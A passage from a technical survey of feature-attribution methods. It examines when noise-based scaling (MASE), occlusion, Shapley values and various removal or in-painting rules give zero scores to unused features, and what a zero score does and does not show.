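| 1 | 16% | −1 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Change in output on deletion | | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No noise level gives the correct value in any column. For the step, the highest attribution is 0.48, at a noise level where one factor in 44 is negative and reverses a word's embedding.

### Choosing the noise scale

Yang and colleagues set the noise level to 0.1 but don't say whether this is a standard deviation or a variance. Their notation, in which $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix, suggests a variance. The standard deviation would then be 0.32 rather than 0.1, and the attribution for the step would be 0.36 rather than 0.000015.

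Luo and colleagues' warning about weak noise applies to the step, because the output is flat around $c = 1$. They also warn against very strong noise, which makes the images look random and moves them out of the original's neighbourhood. After trying various levels on many images, they chose a standard deviation of about 0.02, which changes the predicted probabilities without greatly changing the image. This avoids a blank map, but the map still doesn't describe deletion. Choosing a level because it changes the predictions also makes it harder to notice when a model is truly insensitive to small changes.

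*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) chooses the noise scale separately for each text. It adds Gaussian noise to the embedding of one token (a word or part of one) at a time and uses a binary search to find the largest scale at which the model still predicts the same next token. It then takes the smallest of these scales across all the tokens, applies noise of that size to each token in turn, and records the drop in the predicted token's probability. A token that doesn't affect the model's output gets exactly zero, because the method subtracts two equal probabilities. But a zero shows only that noise of that size didn't change the probability.

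They compared several ways of setting the scale on six language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of a method's faithfulness to that of random attributions, so higher is better. On a set of factual prompts, their searched scale averaged 1.81, compared with 1.09 for noise with a fixed scale of 1. A simpler rule, which divides the noise by its expected length, averaged 1.72 and beat the searched scale on both Gemma models. Their claim that the searched scale is consistently best therefore holds for only four of the six models.

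### Results measured by deletion

Yang and colleagues tested MASE on two kinds of text classifier. They trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, on IMDB film reviews (81.0% accuracy) and Reuters news stories (84.2%), and fine-tuned BERT on IMDB (89.3%). Each explanation used 1,000 model runs. They then masked the $k$ highest-scoring words in texts that the model had classified correctly and measured the share that the model now got wrong. The table shows this share for $k = 10$.

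| Method | LSTM, IMDB | LSTM, Reuters | BERT, IMDB | BERT, Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 11.6% | 9.9% | 3.9% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 17.5% | 12.3% | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| SHAP | 89.5% | 15.0% | 17.1% | 28.4% |
| Length of the gradient | 25.8% | 26.6% | 12.9% | 7.5% |
| MASE | 81.7% | 73.2% | 32.2% | 35.8% |
| MASE_Sparse | 81.8% | 64.6% | 32.2% | 36.2% |

MASE does well here, especially on Reuters. It estimates a word's importance by scaling, while the test measures it by deletion, so the two methods seem to agree fairly well for the highest-scoring words in these models. But the test never masks words with scores near zero, so it gives no evidence about the null property.

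Yang and colleagues also don't say what replaces a masked word. Their formula gives the share of predictions that stay correct, but they discuss the figures as the share that become wrong. They report results for BERT on Reuters but describe training it only on IMDB. They say they excluded SHAP for BERT because the version they used doesn't support it, yet their results include SHAP figures for BERT.

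The comparison leaves out the gradient multiplied by the embedding, the value MASE approaches as its noise shrinks. The gradient method in the table uses only the gradient's length, which has no sign and isn't multiplied by the embedding. Part of MASE's advantage over it may therefore come from the multiplication rather than the noise.

The choice of test can change which method does best. In an experiment on a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 national statistics, Han and colleagues altered the lowest-scoring features of 100 examples and measured how much the output changed, with less change counting as better. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion did best when the test replaced those features with zero, while SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best when it added Gaussian noise. Gradient times input did well in the replacement test, which is some reason to expect scaling to resemble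 deletion more closely than additive noise does.

Han and colleagues also prove that if a linear explanation fits well on one set of perturbed inputs, there is always another set on which its worst error is at least a fixed amount. This minimum is zero if the model is linear, and larger the further the model is from linear.

Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in their tests of LEG. They masked pixels in order of importance until VGG-19, an image classifier, changed its top prediction. When they masked by shifting each pixel's brightness by 100 in the direction given by the sign of its attribution, they had to mask an average of 16.3% of the image with LEG and 25.1% with KernelSHAP. When they masked with the average colour, the figures were 11.8% for LEG and 7.4% for KernelSHAP. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent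 XAI Benchmarks*, point out that both the explanations and the tests that rank them involve removing features.

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues estimate attributions with noise but test them with a measure from *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023). This measure randomly sets some of the numbers in each token's embedding to zero, in proportion to the token's score. On the factual prompts, their method beat occlusion by 1.81 to 0.46. In another test, a separate language model was given only the top-scoring half of the words and had to predict the answer. It was correct for 51% of prompts when the words were selected by occlusion scores and 45% when they were selected by their method's scores. This result depends partly on what the second model has learned, so it is weaker evidence about the model under study.

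### The case for noise

Someone might still prefer noise despite these errors, because deletion can produce text unlike anything in the model's training data. Yang and colleagues argue that the embedding of a masked text may be far from that of the original. They also object that the choice of replacement token affects the explanation and that no study has checked whether different choices give consistent results. Noise avoids both problems, at least when it is small.

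But a slightly stretched embedding is not an ordinary input either, since it matches no word in the vocabulary. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues warn that changing embeddings can also produce inputs unlike those a model was trained on, so they limit the noise. The case is weaker still for BERT, whose original training used masked words throughout. Yang and colleagues cite this training to explain why masking changed BERT's predictions less than the LSTMs'.

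Scaling also needs more access to the model than deletion does. MASE feeds altered embeddings into the network, so people who can only send text to a commercial language model can't use it.

### Restoring the guarantee

The simplest fix is to state the claim in terms of scaling. If scaling word $i$ by $c_i$ never changes the output, whatever the other words' scaling factors are, then the word's expected MASE attribution is zero. To test the premise, one can draw new values for $c_i$, keep the other factors fixed and compare the outputs.

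If the claim must be about deletion, the factors should be 0 or 1. The linear fit then has the null property for deletion, provided the factors are independent and the fit includes an intercept. Yang and colleagues note that MASE reduces to a form of LIME when its perturbations remove whole words.

For some models, a null word receives zero without any change to the noise. Suppose $F$ is a sum of products, each containing any given factor at most once, such as $2c_1 + 3c_1c_2$. A null word's factor then cannot appear in $F$, so the word's attribution is zero. If the noise is independent, every word's attribution equals its occlusion value, because each remaining factor averages 1. Under these conditions, if either of two words is enough to make a review positive, MASE gives both zero, as occlusion did for the two sheep.

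For other models, a limit on curvature bounds the error. If the second derivative of $h$ never exceeds $M$ in size between 0 and 1, Taylor's theorem gives

$$\big|\,[h(1)-h(0)] - h'(1)\,\big| \le \frac{M}{2}.$$

MASE measures the slope $h'(1)$ as its noise shrinks to zero. For $c(1-c)$, $M = 2$ and the error is exactly 1, so the bound cannot be improved. The bound is of little practical use for a large network, because $M$ is usually unknown and may be very large.

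An easier test is to delete each word in turn, which shows whether a word with a score near zero can be removed without changing the output. For an 80-word text, this takes 80 runs on top of MASE's 1,000. A word that can be removed this way may still not be null, because its effect may appear only when other words are missing too.

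## What replaces the removed features

Whether a feature is null depends on both the model and the removal rule. Under some removal rules, a feature the model never uses can receive as much credit as the one it relies on.

### From black squares to in-painting

*Hide and Seek* (2026), which explains image models by hiding concepts, replaces what it hides with a fixed value, either black or the average colour of the ImageNet photographs, (124, 116, 104) on a scale from 0 to 255. Satellite images have no such standard scale, so for these the method takes its constants from the range and mean of each wavelength band.

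*Hide and Seek* blurs the whole image with a standard deviation of 20 pixels and copies the blurred version into the hidden region. This removes detail but keeps most of the region's average colour, though some colour from outside the region leaks in near the edge. LIME does something similar by default, filling each superpixel with its own mean colour.

Other rules take replacements from data. Write $x_S$ for the features that stay and $X_{\bar S}$ for random values of the others. Marginal replacement draws those values from the dataset without looking at the features that stay, whereas conditional fill-in uses only values that could occur alongside them:

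$$g_{\text{marg}}(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad g_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

For images, people approximate conditional fill-in with an in-painting model, which generates plausible content from the surrounding pixels. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) describes two versions of LIME that do this: LIME-G, which uses the in-painter DeepFill, and LILI, which uses LaMa. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) explains the motive: masking and blurring tend to produce images unlike any in the dataset. Medical researchers have used in-painting to replace lesions with healthy-looking tissue.

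| Removal rule | What fills the gap | Does the fill depend on what remains? | Is every ignored feature null? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | A constant | No | Yes |
| Blur of the full image | A blurred copy | No | Yes |
| Marginal replacement | Values from random examples | No | Yes |
| Conditional fill-in | Values that fit the remaining features | Yes | No |
| In-painting | Generated content that fits the remaining pixels | Yes | No |

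### Why the fill must not depend on what remains

Suppose $f$ ignores feature $i$. Take any group $S$ without $i$, and let $R$ be all the other features outside $S$. Under marginal replacement,

$$g(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_i, X_R)\big] = E\big[f(x_S, x_i, X_R)\big] = g(S\cup\{i\}).$$

The middle step swaps the random $X_i$ for the actual $x_i$, which changes nothing because $f$ does not depend on that feature. The last step holds because $X_R$ has the same distribution whether or not the method keeps feature $i$. Feature $i$ is therefore null. A fixed replacement value is the special case in which the random draws never vary. This case includes a blurred copy of the original image, because the copy is fixed for a given image.

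Under conditional fill-in, the middle step still works but the last one doesn't:

$$g(S) = E\big[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid x_S\big], \qquad g(S\cup\{i\}) = E\big[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid x_S, x_i\big].$$

Both lines average the same function, but the second uses $x_i$ to choose values for $X_R$. If feature $i$ carries information about features that the model does use, keeping it changes the values filled in for them, and so changes the score. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the two rules coincide when all the features are independent, so the problem disappears in that case.

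Marginal replacement has two versions, and the proof covers both. The removed values can all come from a single random example, or each can come from a different one. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, two binary features are always equal, 0 and 1 are equally likely, and $f = x_1x_2$. With both features removed, the average output is 0.5 under the first version and 0.25 under the second.

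In-painting fails for the same reason as conditional fill-in. Suppose a photograph shows a sheep in region 1 and its shadow in region 2, and the classifier uses only region 1, scoring 0.9 if it contains a sheep and 0.1 otherwise. If only the sheep is hidden, the in-painter draws a new sheep half the time because the shadow is still visible. If both are hidden, it draws grass. The average score is 0.9 with the sheep kept, 0.5 with only the shadow kept and 0.1 with neither. The Shapley values are therefore 0.6 for the sheep and 0.2 for the shadow, even though the classifier does not use the shadow.

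LILI has a setting that enlarges the hidden area beyond the superpixel, which would presumably remove some such clues. But enlarging the hidden area around a patch of sky may also hide part of a neighbouring sheep, and then the sky is not null either. Large gaps also cause problems. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025), which tests saliency maps by in-painting the pixels they rank highest, hides at most half of the image. When more is hidden, the in-painter often adds another object.

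### Half the credit for an unused feature

The plainest example comes from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Two binary features are always equal, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and the model is $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1$. For the input $(1,1)$, the scores are:

| Features kept | Marginal replacement | Conditional fill-in |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
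| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1/2 and 0 | 1/4 and 1/4 |

The difference comes from the third row, where $x_2 = 1$ is known. There $x_1$ must also be 1, so the score is 1 even though the method has removed $x_1$, the only feature the model reads. As a result, the unused feature $x_2$ gets half the credit. Shapley's null-player axiom still holds, because $x_2$ is not null for $g_{\text{cond}}$, but sensitivity (b), the axiom about features that $f$ ignores, fails.

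Occlusion gives both features zero on this table, as it did for the two sheep, because removing either one alone leaves the conditional score at 1.

Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which the unused feature's credit is large. The data contain three kinds of row, and the model is $f(x,y) = y^2$:

| Probability | $x$ | $y$ | $f = y^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
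| $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ | 1 | 2 | 4 |

With nothing kept, the average output is $25\varepsilon + 2.5(1-\varepsilon) = 2.5 + 22.5\varepsilon$. For the input $(5,5)$, keeping only $x = 5$ gives a conditional score of 25, since $y$ is always 5 in such rows. Keeping only $y$, or both features, also gives 25. The Shapley value of $x$ is therefore

$$\phi_x = \tfrac12\big[25 - (2.5 + 22.5\varepsilon)\big] + \tfrac12\big[25 - 25\big] = 11.25\,(1-\varepsilon),$$

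and $y$ gets the same. The published figure of $22.5/2$ is the limit for small $\varepsilon$. Under marginal replacement, $x$ gets 0 and $y$ gets all $22.5(1-\varepsilon)$.

The credit depends on the row. For the common input $(1,2)$, the same calculation gives $x$ only $-11.25\varepsilon$, because knowing that $x = 1$ provides almost no information about $y$ except that the rare case has not occurred.

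Estimating the conditional average from data can itself add false credit. The most literal method averages the model's output over the training rows that match the kept values exactly. If every value in a row is unique, keeping any single feature leaves only that row. The first feature in each order then gets all the credit, so averaging over orders gives every feature an equal share, even a column of random numbers.

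Sundararajan and Najmi examined a linear model of diabetes progression trained on data from 442 patients. The model used only three of ten features, but the other seven had non-zero conditional values. The attributions changed when rows with close, rather than identical, values counted as matches, and it was unclear how close the values should be. Some of the credit given to unused features may reflect real correlations, but the method can't separate it from the effects of sparse data.

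### The case for marginal replacement

Janzing and colleagues argue that the dispute comes from mixing up two kinds of conditional expectation. Learning that a person is tall changes the weight we expect them to have, but typing a larger height into a program does not change the weight already entered. An explanation of the program concerns the second case, in which someone sets some inputs and leaves the rest alone.

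In causal inference, the notation $do(X_S = x_S)$ means that someone sets the features in $S$ from outside. Janzing and colleagues treat the numbers fed to the algorithm as separate from the real-world attributes they record. Only the former cause the output, so

$$E\big[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big],$$

which is marginal replacement. The intervention breaks the link between the features that stay and those removed, but keeps the links among the removed ones, so all the replacement values should come from a single example. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used marginal ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the approximation was right and the definition wrong. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) agrees, and calls the conditional approach fundamentally flawed for correlated features.

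The experiments supporting marginal replacement are weaker than the argument for it. Janzing and colleagues tested marginal and conditional replacement on linear models and took $\alpha_j(x_j - E[X_j])$ as the correct attribution, where $\alpha_j$ is the feature's coefficient. That formula is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so marginal replacement was bound to match it, apart from sampling error.

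A test on loans has the same problem. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict defaults, then set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their averages, one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. But in this model, setting a feature to its average changes the log-odds by exactly its marginal attribution. The test does show that an applicant who wants to change the bank's decision should look at marginal values, since changing a feature that the model ignores has no effect.

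### The case for conditional fill-in

Defenders of conditional values reply that marginal replacement runs the model on impossible inputs. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, show a handwritten digit with some pixels replaced by pixels from other digits. The resulting images are not digits, and the model was not trained to handle them.

Frye and colleagues built datasets of 10,000 points with 20 features each to show that this leads to bad explanations. In 99% of the points, all 20 features were noisy copies of one hidden binary value. In the other 1%, the first five features copied the opposite value. A model learned to detect these outliers with 100% accuracy. An explanation counted as correct if the first five features received the five largest attributions. Marginal values failed this test in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise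 level and two-thirds at the highest, while conditional values failed far less often.

The failures arise because splicing two normal points together often produces a mixture of zeros and ones, which looks like an outlier. The model does respond to such mixtures, so the marginal values are not wrong about the model. But they are misleading about why a particular point is unusual in the data, which is what the test is about.

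The second argument is about information. In the example with two equal features, the models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ give the same output for every input that can occur. Marginal values credit only $x_1$ for the first model and only $x_2$ for the second. Conditional values are $(1/4, 1/4)$ for both, and in general they are the same for any two models that agree on every input that can occur.

The choice between marginal and conditional values matters for sensitive attributes. Frye and colleagues trained two networks to predict income from census data, penalising the second for depending on sex. The networks made identical predictions for 98.5% of the data. The marginal value for sex was zero in the second network, while the conditional values were similar for both. An auditor looking for indirect discrimination would want to know that the predictions still carry information about sex. Sundararajan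 and Najmi worry that someone who sees credit for a protected attribute will wrongly conclude that the model uses it. Which concern is more serious depends on whether the auditor's rule applies to the model's inputs or its effects.

Chen and colleagues conclude that both rules are useful. They trained a linear model on health records from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, leaving out body mass index (BMI). Marginal replacement gave BMI zero, which is the right answer for someone explaining the model. Conditional fill-in gave it credit because BMI correlates with waist size and other features in the model.

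Conditional values may be more useful to someone studying biology. In a simulation with 1,000 genes, 40 of which determined the response to a drug, ranking genes by their conditional values found more of the 40 than the alternative did. The model was a Lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Chen and colleagues note that an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, can provide some of the same benefit. Part of the improvement in this simulation could therefore be had by changing the model instead.

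Later work mostly keeps this division. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) prefers marginal values for explaining a model and conditional values for explaining the system it belongs to. Sarpong and Commey likewise present the two rules as answers to different questions. The proof above also suggests a compromise, because the change in the conditional score when feature $i$ joins $S$ splits into two parts:

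$$\underbrace{E\big[f(x_S,x_i,X_R) - f(x_S,X_i,X_R) \mid x_S\big]}_{\text{the model's use of } i} + \underbrace{E\big[f(x_S,x_i,X_R)\mid x_S,x_i\big] - E\big[f(x_S,x_i,X_R)\mid x_S\big]}_{\text{what } i \text{ reveals about other features}}.$$

*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes reporting two parts of this kind. The first is always zero for a feature the model ignores. When $f = x_1$ and the features are always equal, $x_1$ gets $1/4 + 0$ and $x_2$ gets $0 + 1/4$, so the unused feature can be identified by its first part.

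Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, object to both marginal replacement and conditional fill-in because neither accounts for which features cause which. A degree may lead to a senior post, but granting someone a degree doesn't make them older. Marginal replacement leaves out the degree's effect on the post, and conditional fill-in treats the degree as if it also affected age. Their do-Shapley values let an intervention on one feature change the features it causes, and a feature with no causal path to the output gets zero.

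Zero has yet another meaning here because it depends on the causal graph. In the example with $f = x_1$, the unused $x_2$ gets 0 if $x_1$ causes $x_2$ or if something else causes both, but $1/4$ if $x_2$ causes $x_1$. The data and the model are the same in all three cases, so someone has to supply the graph.

### Features that already equal their replacement

Fixed and marginal replacement give no credit to unused features, but they can also give zero to a feature the model relies on. For example, the pure black sky was null under a black fill, even though the model's output was the sky's brightness.

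Averaging over the removed features can also give zero to a feature the model uses. In a linear model, the marginal Shapley value is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is zero for a feature at its mean $\mu_i$, however large the coefficient $\beta_i$. Janzing and colleagues think this is correct, since a feature at its average does nothing to explain why the output differs from the average. But readers who don't know that the value explains this difference may see a zero for an applicant of average age and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use age.

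LIME's default fill leaves regions of uniform colour unchanged and preserves the average colour of every region. If a model's output depends only on each superpixel's average colour, LIME would therefore assign zero to every superpixel in every image. Blur has a weaker version of the same problem.

It can also be useful to choose replacement values that match the input on some features, so that those features get zero. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a refused loan with a replacement that matches the applicant on everything the applicant can't change, such as age. The explanation then covers only what the applicant could do differently.

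A feature that already equals its fixed replacement value gets zero even if the model uses it. When this is unwanted, the calculation can be repeated with a second value, for example white as well as black, since no pixel can equal both. A feature that the model ignores still gets zero each time. Marginal replacement helps in a similar way, except for features that hardly vary in the data, such as the corner pixels of handwritten digits.

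### Masked inputs unlike the training data

The null property concerns the masked scores, so its proof holds even if the masked images are unrealistic. But the attributions then describe how the model responds to unrealistic images. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that a model can behave differently on perturbed inputs than on real ones, even if it makes no errors on real data.

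Suppose the two-sheep classifier also lowers its score by 0.03 for every black rectangle, wherever it is. The Shapley values become 0.43 for each sheep and 0.03 for the sky. The sky now gets credit, even though replacing it with another ordinary sky would not change the score. Blackening the sky does change the output, so the null property still holds.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured the extent of such effects. They divided 10,000 ImageNet test images into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and removed the patches step by step. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 26 million parameters. For ViT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million parameters, they dropped the patches from the input sequence, since a transformer doesn't need a complete grid.

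As Jain and colleagues blacked out more patches of an image, ResNet-50's predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle when the blacked-out patches were chosen at random. Once a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original class. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. ViT-S kept its original prediction for much longer, and its new predictions tended to be related to the old ones.

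The bias affected LIME. Jain and colleagues explained the same predictions with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed little more than random ones. They then removed the top-ranked patches and counted how many predictions changed. For ResNet-50, LIME's ranking changed no more predictions than rankings made for other networks or a random ranking. For ViT-S, a transformer, the ranking made for it changed the most. The transformer's explanations also agreed perfectly across colours, but this is not evidence of accuracy, because its patches were dropped rather than filled with a colour.

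If a method drops patches instead of replacing their content, a patch whose content never affects the output may not be null. Suppose a model averages one number per patch, and the third patch always contributes 0, whatever it shows. With contributions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0, the output is 0.6. Dropping the third patch raises the output to 0.9, because the model then averages over two patches instead of three.

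Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five removal rules for text in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how much accuracy BERT and RoBERTa classifiers lost on two datasets, training each model with ten random seeds. Accuracy fell least when they stopped the model from attending to a token or replaced the token with the mask token used in pretraining. Replacing a token's embedding with zeros was up to 10.45 points worse. Averaging over plausible words from a language model, the closest of the five to conditional fill-in, was regularly more than 10 points worse.

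Hase and colleagues treat lost accuracy as a sign that the input is unlike the model's training data. This is doubtful when plausible words replace the removed ones, because the new words can turn a favourable review into an unfavourable one. The model may then classify an ordinary sentence correctly but be marked wrong because the original label no longer fits.

Another, more careful objection to unfamiliar inputs is that if the training data contained no masks, the random seed and other arbitrary choices largely determine the model's output on a masked text. That output is still a fact about the model, and nobody needs to ask what a different model would have done. But people expect an explanation to show what the model learned from data, and an explanation based on this output partly shows the effects of those arbitrary choices.

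### Training with masks, surrogates and corrections

The direct remedy is to include masked inputs in the training data. Jain and colleagues retrained their networks with half the patches removed at random. This fixed most of the problem in ResNet-50, and LIME's ranking for it then beat the other rankings. Hase and colleagues added a masked copy of every training text, keeping between 5% and 50% of the tokens. Accuracy on masked texts improved by up to 22.9 points, while accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets.

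Training with masks produces a different model, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge. A model trained without masks on two equal features may use only $x_1$. If $x_1$ is sometimes missing during training, the model learns to use $x_2$ in its place. With a fixed replacement value, the null property still holds for ignored features, but the model no longer ignores $x_2$. The resulting attributions are fine for someone who will deploy the retrained model, but they do not explain the original one.

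One can also leave the model alone and train a second model, a surrogate, to predict the first model's output from masked inputs. Frye and colleagues propose learning the masked scores directly in this way. With squared error, the best prediction from the features in $S$ is the average output given those features:

$$\arg\min_h\, E\big[(f(X) - h(X_S))^2\big] = E\big[f(X) \mid X_S\big].$$

A perfect surrogate therefore reproduces the results of conditional fill-in, including the credit given to unused features, without generating replacement values. If $f = x_1$ and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, the surrogate learns to predict the output from $x_2$, so $x_2$ still receives $1/4$. Qiu and colleagues' inlier score also relies on a second network, but uses it to give unfamiliar images less weight.

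*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) presents MCal, a correction that takes less compute. MCal applies one linear map, $R(z) = Wz + b$, to the class scores $z$ before they become probabilities. It fits $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the model's prediction on the full input. The fitting problem is convex, so any local minimum is global. Fitting needs no access to the model's weights, which stay unchanged.

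They measure the bias by the divergence between the class frequencies that the model predicts on masked and on full inputs:

$$\sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c},$$

where $q_c$ is the share of masked inputs assigned to class $c$ and $p_c$ is the share of full inputs. For two classes that start at 50% each, a value of 0.17 means a shift to about 78% and 22%. The measure covers only the totals, so errors that cancel between classes leave it at zero.

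In the reported tests on medical images, exam questions and tables, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining did. Retraining gave uneven results, leaving a bias of 0.0007 on brain scans but 0.17 and 0.15 on two sets of exam questions. Filling in average values was also inconsistent. On two of the tables, the built-in handling of missing values in XGBoost, a tree-based model, may have made the bias worse.

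Sridhar and colleagues also report better LIME and SHAP explanations of brain scans after correction with MCal. Their test keeps only the top-ranked regions and checks whether the model's confidence drops. MCal trains predictions on masked inputs to match those on full inputs, so some of this improvement could occur even if the rankings were no better.

A single correction preserves null features, because if hiding a region leaves the class scores unchanged, it also leaves $R(z)$ unchanged. But Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each fraction of hidden features, because the bias grows with that fraction. Hiding a null region then changes which correction applies and can change the output, even if the region was already black, as some patches of brain scans are.

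For example, suppose the correction raises the "tumour" score by an amount that depends only on how many of the 16 patches are hidden, from 0 when none are hidden to 0.8 when all are. By symmetry, this adds $-0.05$ to every patch's Shapley value, including patches the model ignores. Using the same correction for every fraction of hidden patches avoids the problem, but it removed less of the bias in their tests.

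## What a zero score does and does not show

The null property guarantees that a null feature scores zero. People often read saliency maps as if the converse were also true, so that a feature scoring zero doesn't matter. For example, researchers in a study of clinical trials, cited in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

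When a score is a weighted sum of differences, a zero does not in general show that the feature changes nothing. Occlusion, Shapley values and Banzhaf values are all weighted sums of the differences $d(S) = g(S\cup\{i\}) - g(S)$, where $S$ is a group of the other features. With $n$ features there are $2^{n-1}$ of these differences, and a suitable $g$ can give them any values. If $n \ge 2$, there is therefore always a $g$ whose differences are not all zero but whose weighted sum is zero. This happens either because the method puts no weight on the groups where the feature matters, or because positive and negative differences cancel.

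### Redundancy

In the photograph of two sheep and sky, occlusion gives each sheep zero because the other one is still visible. Hiding both sheep lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.1, so their individual zeros do not show that both can be removed without changing the score. Any number of null features can be removed together without changing the score, because removing a null feature has no effect regardless of which other features are already hidden.

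Shapley values give each sheep 0.4. Occlusion is better for checking whether the model can do without one particular region, while Shapley values are better for showing what the model relies on. If a hospital's tag appears in two corners of an X-ray and the classifier needs only one of them, occlusion gives both tags zero. Hiding regions in pairs would reveal them, but an image with 64 regions has 2,016 pairs, and finding three copies of the tag would require testing 41,664 triples.

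A useful feature can score near zero even when the model is retrained without it. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) tested this retraining approach, known as leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), on simulated data in which the useful features came in nearly identical pairs. LOCO gave the useful features scores about as small as those of pure noise, because the retrained model could use the other feature in the pair.

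With such twins, equally accurate models may also rely on different members of the pair, which statisticians call the Rashomon property. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) uses this property to show that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear. If two good models rank the twins in opposite orders, a single ranking for both must be wrong for one of the models. A zero for one twin may therefore be specific to one training run.

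### Cancellation

Take the exclusive-or again, where the score is 1 only if exactly one of two features is visible. Showing feature 1 raises the score by 1 if feature 2 is hidden and lowers it by 1 if feature 2 is visible, so

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(0-1) = 0.$$

Feature 2 also gets a Shapley value of zero, although each feature changes the score in every case. Occlusion gives each feature $-1$. With two features, reporting both the occlusion and Shapley values would show whether a feature changes nothing, because together they determine the feature's two differences in score. With $n$ features, this would take $2^{n-1}$ such values per feature.

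The zeros also depend on the removal rule. For a model that is the exclusive-or of its two inputs, evaluated at $(1,1)$, both features get zero if the replacement value is 0. If the replacements are fair coin tosses instead, the model's average output is 0 when both features stay and 1/2 otherwise, so each feature gets $-1/4$.

For a model with continuous outputs, exact cancellation would be a coincidence, though near-cancellation need not be. Exact cancellation is common when the score can only be 0 or 1. With three features, there are 256 possible functions $g$ of this kind. Feature 1 has a Shapley value of zero for 44 of them but is null for only 16.

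### Measures with a guarantee in both directions

Cancellation is impossible if the feature's effect never changes sign. Suppose keeping feature $i$ never lowers the score, so every $d(S)$ is at least zero. If all the weights are positive, the weighted sum is zero only when every difference is zero, so a Shapley or Banzhaf value of zero proves that the feature is null. The two-sheep classifier satisfies the assumption, but occlusion still fails on it because most of occlusion's weights are zero.

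The assumption is unnecessary for the total Sobol index, which squares the differences before averaging them and therefore has the two-way guarantee proved earlier. The table compares exact values, without sampling error.

| Measure | When a zero proves that the feature is null |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | The score has no interactions between features |
| Shapley and Banzhaf values | The feature never lowers the score, or never raises it |
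| HSIC | Not in general: it gives zero to both features of an exclusive-or at keep probability 1/2 |
| Total HSIC | Independent masks with keep probability 1/2, and a suitable kernel |
| Total Sobol index | Independent on/off masks with keep probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, and a score that varies |

Sampling weakens all of these guarantees. Suppose an image contains ten sheep and the classifier needs to see only one. A given sheep then affects the score only when the other nine are hidden, which happens in one of 512 settings. If someone runs the model with and without that sheep in 32 random settings, there is a 94% chance of seeing no difference. In general, if $N$ random pairs show no change, one can be 95% confident only that the feature matters in fewer than about $3/N$ of the settings. Proving that a feature is null from model outputs alone requires running all $2^n$ masks,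 because the model might respond to the feature in any mask left untried. Someone who knows the model's structure can prove it much faster, for example when no path in a decision tree tests the feature.

### Kinds of null importance

A feature can be unimportant in several senses, and a zero score is evidence only about the sense the method measures. Raskutti and colleagues call each sense a "null importance".

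| Null importance | The feature is unimportant if |
|---|---|
| Global functional | The model ignores it for all inputs |
| Local functional | The model ignores it for inputs near the one explained |
| Pointwise functional | The model's derivative with respect to it is zero at the input |
| Marginal statistical | It is statistically independent of the outcome |
| Conditional statistical | It is independent of the outcome once all other features are known |
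| Risk-based | The best model of a given class predicts equally well without it |
| Causal | Setting it from outside does not change the distribution of the outcome |

Global functional nullity implies the local kind, which implies the pointwise kind. The other senses can come apart, as these examples from Raskutti and colleagues show:

- If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are always equal and the model returns their average, each is conditionally null because the other one supplies all its information. But the model uses both. It returns 0 at $(0,0)$ and 1 at $(2,0)$.
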